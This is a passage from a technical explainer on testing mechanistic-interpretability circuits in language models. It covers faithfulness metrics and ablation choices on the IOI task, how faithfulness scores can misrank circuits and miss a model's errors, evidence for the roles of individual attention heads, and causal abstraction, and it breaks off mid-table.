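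There are two metrics, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, and others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer. Suppose faithfulness rises from 1.1 to 1.3 between circuits with 10% and 20% of the edges. This range adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 to CPR, where higher is better, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to CMD, where lower is better. Leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit could push faithfulness above 1 in this way. CMD is the more suitable metric for explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

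Both numbers depend mostly on large circuits. Sizes from 20% to 100% of the edges make up about 80% of the horizontal axis, while sizes up to 1%, small enough that a person might hope to understand the circuit, make up less than 1%. The curve itself is a better guide than either number for choosing a method to find small circuits.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified, so they could check the edges directly. They scored methods on this model by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit. Guessing gives about 0.5, and the best method reached 0.81. Patching every edge one at a time, which measures each edge's individual effect exactly, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same method had the best CMD, 0.02, compared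 with 0.75 for random circuits.

The results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a method can do very well at reproducing behaviour in one model and badly at finding the right edges in another. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They add that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. EAP-IG did best overall in their tests. It refines edge attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

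### The choice of ablation changes the verdict

MIB fixes the ablation for everyone, but outside the benchmark researchers choose their own. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved: how detailed the graph is; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to intervene on; whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. When they varied such choices on published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed a great deal.

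Later measurements on the IOI circuit give a sense of scale. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads at 0.96 with mean ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation. Seth and colleagues compared methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with one run per method. Three of their circuits show how the ranking can reverse:

| Method | Faithfulness, patching from corrupted prompts | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Share of 15 published IOI heads recovered |
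|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-GP (a variant with an adaptive path) | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| CD-T (traces contributions forward, without gradients) | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

CD-T is the worst of the three under patching but the best under zero ablation. It recovered none of the published heads because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their search. So we can't tell from the last column which circuit is right either.

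The scores differ because the replacement values determine what the rest of the model still contributes. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Those averages keep what such sentences have in common, such as where a name belongs, but lose the information about which name occurs twice. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would also have kept the fact that some name is repeated, which is part of the answer. Zero ablation removes even the shared information, so the circuit has to handle the grammar as well. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform. A circuit can therefore pass the test with one ablation and fail it with another without contradiction. They ask researchers to be precise about what they claim, and don't name one correct ablation.

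The direction of the test also matters. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values. A faithful circuit should give the model's usual answer either way. But in the second version, the components outside the circuit still run and can use the restored values. A circuit that finds the right information but lacks the heads that turn it into an answer could pass, because heads outside the circuit can do that step.

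A test that is less detailed than the claim can also leave part of the claim untested. The IOI circuit specifies edges, but Wang and colleagues evaluated it by ablating whole heads, so any connection between two retained heads stayed in place, whether or not the circuit included it.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

A score that changes with the ablation method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues found that it often does not (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, October 2026). They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence from the model's outputs. They measured behaviour on another 100, always with resample ablation, and usually by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong. They counted a pair as misranked when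 the circuit with better faithfulness did worse on the behavioural measure.

The first comparison used variants of known circuits, made by swapping some components for others, to exclude the effects of search algorithms. With resampling for both measures, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of variants on four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on the year-completion task, slightly more than random choice would. In those misranked pairs, the favoured circuit was on average about 26 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts.

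They then compared circuits that four automated methods returned. On the same four tasks, with resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Other metrics did not solve the problem, and logit difference and probability difference produced similar rates.

These rates somewhat overstate the problem. When selecting by faithfulness gave the worse of two discovered circuits under resampling, the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the method. One point is a single prompt out of 100, so some of these pairs are near-ties whose order might reverse with new prompts.

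KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, so its distribution is almost the same (a divergence of about 0.001) but its answer is the opposite. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, so its answer is the same but its distribution is very different (a divergence of about 0.49). The first circuit scores better on KL divergence and the second scores better on answer agreement, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

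Large losses are harder to dismiss, and they were much more common with zero ablation. Among the variants of known circuits on the four language-model tasks, 10,607 of 16,234 misrankings under zero ablation led to a loss of at least five points, compared with 333 of 2,879 under resampling. This is strong evidence against choosing circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation. The evidence against resampling is weaker, but it is enough reason not to choose between two circuits based on a small difference in score.

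Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. The retained components receive altered inputs, and one circuit may perform better on those inputs than another for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the original and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

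That supports their explanation, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and needed only one success. To interpret the 96, we would want to know how often the same search overturns rankings that were already right. Geng and colleagues warn that the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score.

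Their standard for "worse" also relies on an intervention, resampling. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. The published circuit for completing Python docstrings matched the model on only 34% of their held-out prompts, and several automated methods found circuits that did better on average.

### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

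Overall agreement can be high even when a circuit misses nearly all of the model's mistakes. Take 1,000 prompts, 10 of which the model gets wrong. A circuit agrees with the model on 98% of its successes and 15% of its errors:

(0.98 × 990 + 0.15 × 10) / 1,000 = 971.7 / 1,000 = 97.2%

A circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with the model 99.0% of the time and reproduce none of its errors.

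In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported this pattern in real circuits. They split the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then measured agreement separately on each group. To count as agreeing on an error, a circuit had to give the same wrong answer. On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the results were:

| IOI circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement on successes | Agreement on errors |
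|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Edge Pruning learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, and its row shows the average of three runs. There are only two names to choose from, so random guessing would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits matched fewer than half, so they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. With resample ablation, every circuit matched more of the model's errors (between 17.6% and 51.4%) and fewer of its successes (between 91.2% and 97.8%).

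ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning were all used to find circuits that match the model's full output distribution, with no bonus for correct answers, so the search objective does not obviously explain why the circuits reproduced errors less well than successes. The rarity of errors does not fully explain it either. In Gemma-2 2B on the harder set of multiple-choice science questions in MIB, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the successes and only 54.4% of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

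A more serious alternative is that the model only barely preferred its answer in most of its errors. A small disturbance will flip such an answer, whether it was right or wrong. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a success for which the margin between the model's top two answers was within 0.1 logits of the error's margin.

This control removed some of the gaps. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all successes, 54.9% of the errors, and only 46.7% of the successes with margins like the errors'. In that case, the circuit did poorly on close calls in general, whether the model was right or wrong. In Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit and every ablation. It barely changed for the manual circuit with mean ablation,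 which matched 94.9% of the successes with similar margins and 14.8% of the errors.

In a few settings, the circuit matched the model's errors at least as well as its successes. On the docstring task, where a small model chose the wrong argument name in about 35% of cases, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges matched 66.3% of both successes and errors under resampling. With mean ablation, it matched slightly more errors (69.4%) than successes (65.6%). However, the gap between the two can also shrink because the circuit matches fewer successes. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on successes dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

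Among the four docstring circuits, the higher a circuit's normalised faithfulness under mean ablation, the smaller the share of errors it matched. The most faithful circuit scored 1.017 and matched 35.8% of errors, while the least faithful scored 0.651 and matched 69.4%. Four circuits are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a high faithfulness score can reflect agreement on successes and not on mistakes.

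### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then searched for further heads and token positions to restore beyond those in the manual IOI circuit. They started from the circuit's 26 heads, each at its published position, and penalised additions that reduced agreement on successes. The search added 63. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% (from 32 to 169 of the 225 errors), while agreement on successes fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

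Two controls make this more convincing. Random extensions with matching structure reached 17% to 41%. Adding a constant push towards the repeated name, tuned to lose the same number of successes, reached 20.4%. The extended circuit also did better on both groups under resample ablation, which the search had not used. However, on a further 5,200 prompts, the loss on successes was 0.85 points, above the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

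Some of the missing computation surprisingly seemed to depend on the object being given, which should be irrelevant under the three-step account of IOI. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues took the 137 newly recovered errors and replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of them. When they repeated this with the outputs of the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. So in many of these errors, the object seems to affect which name the model prefers through heads that were already in the circuit. The researchers have not identified which property of the object matters.

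A second route ran through five heads in the first layer, which alter how later heads find the correct name. Inserting that change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

A circuit for IOI needs to reproduce the model's wrong answers if the written claim is that it explains why the model answers as it does, because those errors are part of the behaviour. It doesn't need to if the claim is only that these heads help the model find the right name. An engineer who wants to repair mistakes needs the stronger claim, since a circuit that gives the right name whenever the model errs can't help them find out what went wrong. However, the extended circuit is a good deal harder to understand, because it has 89 entries where the original had 26.

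Agreement on errors is easy to report. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts into successes and errors once, before testing any circuit, and publishing both agreement rates with the number of prompts in each group, the circuit size and the ablation. The counts matter because there may be too few errors to say much about a gap between the rates. Llama-3.1 8B made only 56 errors on their subtraction test, and only 20 of those remained after margin matching. When there are more than two possible answers, it also helps to separate cases where the circuit gives the right answer from cases where it gives a different wrong one. This paper and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* come from largely the same group, at Toronto and McGill, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

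### What a pass allows a researcher to claim

Suppose an IOI circuit passes every test. Its faithfulness is close to 1 under mean and resample ablation, the greedy search finds no damaging subset, each head has a measurable effect, and the circuit reproduces the model's errors about as often as its successes. The researcher could then write: "On sentences from these 15 templates, with all other attention heads ablated and the MLP layers left running, these heads are enough to reproduce GPT-2 small's choice between the two names, including most of its mistakes."

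The qualifications in that sentence are necessary. The manual circuit's scores come from runs in which every MLP layer was active, so they don't show that 26 heads can do the task alone. Results on the 15 templates don't show how the circuit handles a sentence with three names. A greedy search that finds no damaging subset may have missed one, since it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. The retained heads also receive altered inputs during the test, so showing that they can produce the answer under those conditions doesn't establish that they produce it when the whole model is running.

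Even if the components pass the test fully, we still don't know what each head computes or whether another set of components would also pass. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that reproducing errors is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

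## Work out what each component does

Head 9.9, one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit, is a good example of how to test a role claim, because Wang and colleagues did so in several ways. They found it with path patching, by changing only what each head sends to the logits at the last token, "to". When they replaced the signal from 9.9 with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, the logit difference dropped sharply. Replacing the signals from 9.6 and 10.0 also lowered it, while doing the same to 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. At that point they knew that 9.9 helps, but not how. (Most of the figures below cover all three name movers, because Wang and colleagues report few results for 9.9 alone.)

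### Where the head attends

A head's output is a weighted sum:

output = sum over positions of (attention to the position × what the head writes when it reads that position)

The attention pattern shows only the weights in this sum. At "to", the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggests that they find the right name and copy it. But the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names and lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the attention pattern alone can't show whether a head raises or lowers a name's logit.

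A position can also receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found this with the marker that starts a text. The marker ranked as the most important token in 32% of 50 IOI prompts when they divided credit among the input tokens using only attention weights and neuron activations, but in none of them when they also accounted for what each component wrote.

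Strong attention also doesn't show that a head affects the task. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), one head in the language model EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the relevant word on tests of both formality and inflection, but adjusting that attention did not change accuracy. Sharkey and colleagues write that a single head can respond to several unrelated things, so a pattern seen on one dataset may show only part of what the head does.

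### What the head writes

Vocabulary projection estimates which tokens a head's output favours. The researcher takes the dot product of the output with the vector the model uses to compute each token's logit. Suppose the output is (2, −1), the vector for "Mary" is (1.5, 0) and the vector for "John" is (0.5, 1). The score for "Mary" is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0 = 3, and the score for "John" is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so the head favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.

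Wang and colleagues compared these scores with the name movers' attention on 500 samples. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They then tested the copying separately from the choice of name. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, applied the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

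This result, called the copy score, shows that the heads don't just favour names in general. The sentences use 100 first names, so a head that always favoured the same five names would score about 5%.

Vocabulary projection ignores most of what happens after the head writes to the residual stream. The model rescales the stream before computing the logits, so a score of 3 does not mean the logit difference changes by 3. The copy score also uses an early version of the name, while head 9.9 reads a version that eight more layers have modified. The method is less suitable for heads further from the output. For example, the S-inhibition heads change the answer by altering the name movers' queries, and the tokens their outputs favour may not show this.

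### Patching with one difference at a time

Patching can show what information a component's output carries if the two prompts differ in a known way. To test head 9.9, a researcher could take its output from a sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary" and insert it into the original run. If the head copies a name, the logit of "Alice" should rise. The researcher could then repeat the test with a sentence that begins "When John and Mary". If the head writes the name itself, the patched run should still favour "Mary", but if it writes "the answer is the second name", the run should now favour "John", because "John" comes second in the original.

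Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind on the S-inhibition heads. These heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by giving his name or by giving the location of its earlier mention. The researchers created six sets of source sentences with different combinations of the two signals, then patched in the heads' outputs. The results roughly followed a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

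Each variable is 1 if its signal is unchanged and −1 if the signal points to the other person. The name variable is 0 if the source sentence uses unrelated names. When both signals point to the other person, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

Prompts that seem to differ in one way often differ in two. Swapping the names in the opening clause moves the first "John", but it also changes the distance between the two mentions of "John". To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with longer openings, which moved both mentions but kept the distance the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 before patching to 3.57 after, so the "position" signal is probably the distance back to the earlier mention.

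### What the head reads from and writes to

Path patching can test whether one head affects a specific input of another. For example, to find out whether 7.9 affects the query of 9.9, a researcher would:

1. Run the original sentence and a sentence with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original again with 7.9's output from the other sentence and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record the query that 9.9 would compute.
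3. Run the original once more, replace only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

A fall in the logit difference shows that the connection matters. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads this way. Chen and colleagues reached the same result without patching, by tracing contributions through ordinary runs. In all 100 of their prompts, S-inhibition heads were among the contributors to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1 among heads after the first layer. They contributed to the name movers' keys only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. So S-inhibition heads mainly affect the queries, which help determine where the name movers attend.

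Part of the "direct" effect of attention head 9.9 on the logits may pass through MLPs in the last three layers, because path patching froze the other heads but let the MLP layers recompute.

### State the role and try to break it

The evidence supports a claim such as this: "At the last token of an IOI sentence, head 9.9 attends to a name and raises that name's logit. The signals its query receives from the S-inhibition heads largely determine which name it attends to." The claim makes predictions about cases that were not used to form it.

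One such prediction held when Wang and colleagues inverted both S-inhibition signals: the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it.

A harder test would use words other than names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) pairs IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model must copy a word from a list of options in the prompt. The label "name mover" is too narrow if head 9.9 also attends to the correct colour and raises its logit, but the restriction to names looks right if the head does nothing on this task.

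Sentences that repeat both names are another useful test, because the model often gets them wrong. On these sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which ordinary IOI sentences don't contain. If 9.9 has the claimed role, it should attend less to "Mary", and when the model errs, it should often attend to "John" and write his name. If 9.9 still writes "Mary" in those cases, the errors come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues did not study the circuit in detail on these sentences.

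The claim also needs to be checked again in any other model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

### Why an important component may not have the expected role

A component can contribute a lot while acting like a constant. Chen and colleagues' method holds attention weights and neuron activations at the values they take in a normal run, so that each component's input becomes a sum of earlier outputs. It then works backwards and divides the credit for a result among those outputs. The researchers compared IOI sentences with control sentences that have three different names, where there is no repeated name to detect. These are the shares of credit that four heads received for feeding the S-inhibition heads:

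| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Share on IOI | Share on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token head | 10.82% | 14.65% |

Head 0.11 ranks well above head 3.0 by contribution on IOI, but its contribution is about the same when no name repeats, so it is little evidence that the head detects repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large contribution does not imply a causal effect on the task, and that heads in the first layer act like a bias term.

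Head 0.1 complicates this, because it is in the published circuit and its share also stays high on the controls. A head could write a large constant and a small signal about repetition, and the credit score would combine them. So a steady contribution is a reason to doubt a claim about a head's role, but does not refute it. Mean ablation with averages from the control sentences is a better test than zero ablation, because it removes only the signal about repetition. It requires suitable control sentences, which Chen and colleagues did not have for the year-completion task.

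A component may also carry information that later components don't use. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), Quirke trained probes to identify the type of task from the activations of heads that mattered for the task. The probes worked well, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the types of task at least as clearly. A probe's success on a head was therefore no evidence that the head had a special role in the task.

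Backups create the opposite problem by making a component look less important than it is. Suppose head 9.9 and the other name movers directly add 3 to the logit difference, and ablating them causes later heads to add 2.8 more than usual. The logit difference then falls by only 0.2.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative name movers opposed the right answer less strongly, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it. A role measured after an ablation may therefore exist only in the damaged model. It is best to measure each head's direct effect before and after the knockout, and to say which condition a label describes. Wang and colleagues suggest that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

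### A stress test for role claims

Researchers often support a claim about a component's role by showing that removing the component hurts performance on the task, that its activation contains information about the task, and that restoring the activation recovers performance. In June 2026, Quirke tested whether heads that met all three conditions also carried an operation, such as addition, that would work in another prompt.

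He used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 items per task. For each model and task, he looked for heads whose removal harmed performance on that task more than on the others. He then restored each head's original activation, either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's, to see where the model needed it. Finally, he moved activations between prompts that asked for different operations.

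Removing Qwen's five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock times and by at most 0.486 on the other tasks. Restoring the activation of the leading head, 0.0, repaired 82% of the damage when done in the prompt but only 6% when done in the answer. This head seemed a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

Quirke moved a head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This increase doesn't show that the head transferred "add", because the patch raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation. Answers that made no sense for either operation also became more likely. The head was carrying general context from the source prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

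His table of representative results includes eight heads or sets of heads whose main contribution came while the model processed the prompt. None passed the transfer test:

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
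| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 | Slightly wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 | Controls moved similarly |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 83% | +0.088 | Controls moved similarly |

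(A repair above 100% means that the score ended slightly higher than before the ablation.)

To pass, a patch between prompts that match in template, answer options and format but ask for different operations must change which answer the model ranks highest. It must also do more than these controls:

- a patch from a prompt with the same operation but different content, to detect general context;
- a patch from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation, to detect a preference for that answer;
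- a random patch of the same size, to detect the effect of any disturbance.

Patching a prompt with its own activation should change nothing, which checks that the procedure works.

These heads may still carry an operation despite the failures. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and most of the results have no confidence intervals. He also tried the general approach on a state known to be transferable. In Qwen, adding a vector that represents a comparison task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, adding the vector left the success rate at 0. The head tests also tried to override an explicit request, so a real but weaker signal might have failed in the same way.

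In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar patch did override the request, raising success from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two did not form a compact signal that could be moved. Quirke's results are good evidence that the usual tests do not establish a transferable operation, but much weaker evidence that no such operation exists.

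Transfer is also the wrong test for some roles. Head 9.9 is supposed to write a particular name, so moving its output should transfer "Alice", not the ability to copy. The test better suits the claim about the S-inhibition heads, which comes close to passing because swapping positions changed which name the model preferred on average and using random names did not. However, Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, so the result supports a role for the group more than for any one head.

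### Labels for learned features

Learned features raise the same problem. Automated tools usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. The label describes the feature's input but not its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. Only when combined do the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

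They compared the usual method with two that start from the model's output. One projects the feature's vector onto the vocabulary and labels the feature by the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and labels it by the tokens whose logits change most. Projection takes less compute, but only amplification intervenes on the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature in one set of runs and a different random feature in each of two other sets. A second language model then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing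 correctly.

Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, while labels based on vocabulary projection did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, activating-text labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for projection labels. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, projection labels passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for activating-text labels. Labels that combined evidence from all three methods generally did best on both tests.

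The right label depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for business text needs to know what activates the feature, while someone who plans to amplify it needs to know that the model may start writing about war. Explaining the feature's role in a circuit requires both labels, because the circuit depends on when the feature is active and on what it then changes.

### What a good role claim includes

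A claim about what a component does should state which model, inputs and token positions it covers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared heads across seven datasets. Heads that identify the set of possible labels overlapped more between datasets than heads that work out which label fits the current example. Generalizing from one dataset is therefore riskier for the second kind of head.

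Scope also includes how general a component's role is. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help models choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. The paper speculates that these heads may do simpler jobs that happen to help with this in a model with 14 million parameters, but may deal with ambiguity more generally in one with 410 million. "Helps with disambiguation" is a safer label until someone has tested the heads on other tasks.

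A component's role in one task may not carry over to another, even if the evidence for that role is strong. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave this way on random repeated tokens, but in the IOI circuit the S-inhibition heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 to locate the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how this works. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate-token heads for lack of time, including whether the heads' weights detect matching tokens. The labels in a circuit table can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

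The claim should specify inputs on which the component fails or its role is unknown, and at least one alternative explanation that the evidence rules out. For head 9.9, the entry might read: "In GPT-2 small, at the last token of IOI sentences, this head raises the logit of the name it attends to. Its role is untested on sentences that repeat both names. The copy score rules out the explanation that the head favours names in general, but not that it copies any word it attends to."

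## Test whether the roles combine into an algorithm

A researcher can describe every component in a circuit correctly and still not know what the model will output, because the output also depends on how the model combines what the components write. Suppose two heads have activations A and B, both equal to 1 on the prompt under study, and later layers turn them into a logit in one of two ways:

- logit = A + B
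- logit = A × B + 1

Both formulas give 2 on this prompt, and a small increase in either activation raises the logit by the same amount under both. But if another prompt raises both activations to 3, the logit is 6 under one formula and 10 under the other.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Researchers often use an attribution graph to summarise how a model handles a prompt. Each node is a component, and each edge is an estimate of how strongly one component influenced another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small parts, then drew attribution graphs to study how the model closes brackets and chooses gendered pronouns.

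Bushnaq and colleagues call their own explanations "incomplete" because nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without access to the model itself. The edges record how much one node affected another, but not the function that connects them. A full explanation, in their view, would be a computational graph that someone could run from input to output in place of the model.

Gradient-based attributions can also misjudge influence. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely affects that attention, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the signal behind the query might still shift the attention elsewhere.

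The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the S-inhibition heads (2.31 × position + 0.99 × name) goes beyond a role table because it predicts a logit difference from two signals. An algorithm-level account needs relations like this at every step from input to output. Researchers usually test them by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the model and the algorithm still agree.

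### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this with a translation from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. For every permitted change,

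translate(network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

An interchange intervention tests a change to one of the algorithm's variables, using two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source and notes the variable's value, then runs it on the base with that value inserted to predict the network's output. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the variable with those from the source run, and compares the output with the prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two match.

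Take a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that it first computes the intermediate sum a + b, holds it in one internal state, and then adds c. In these five cases (the network's outputs are invented), the researcher replaces that state in the base run with its value from the source run:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's output after the swap | Network's output after the swap | Match |
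|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 6 + 1 + 5 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 | Yes |
| 1 + 1 + 7 | 4 + 5 + 2 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 8 + 0 + 3 | 2 + 2 + 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 5 + 4 + 6 | 3 + 6 + 1 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 + 2 + 8 | 7 + 6 + 4 | 13 + 8 = 21 | 11 | No |

The accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. The top row is a good test because other explanations predict different outputs. If the state held the final answer, the output would be 12. If it held only a, the output would be 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. If the network ignored the state, the output would stay at 9. The fourth row is not a useful test because a + b is 9 in both inputs, so a swap with no effect would also pass. Without that row, the accuracy is 3/4, or 75%.

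The failure is the most informative case because it suggests a better hypothesis. The network answered 11, which is 3 + 8, as if the swap had moved only the last digit of 13. This state may therefore hold only the last digit of a + b, with the carry kept elsewhere in the network. The four matches don't show that the addition has already happened, because they would also occur if the state held a and b separately and a later layer added them.

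Real networks rarely encode a variable in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map by gradient descent, using the algorithm's predictions as the training target, and usually restricts it to rotations.

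### What MIB's causal-variable track found

Besides its circuit track, MIB has a track for methods that locate a named variable. Each submission pairs a variable with features of the network's activations, and the benchmark scores the pairing with interchange interventions on fixed pairs of inputs.

The tests on multiple-choice questions show why the choice of pairs matters. Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first finds the position of the right answer, then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is D in a base with choices labeled A to D, and Q in a source with choices labeled P to S. After the swap, the model should answer B, the second letter in the base, if the swapped features hold the position, and Q if they hold the letter.

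For Llama-3.1 8B, the results on the easier science questions and on two-digit addition were as follows. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
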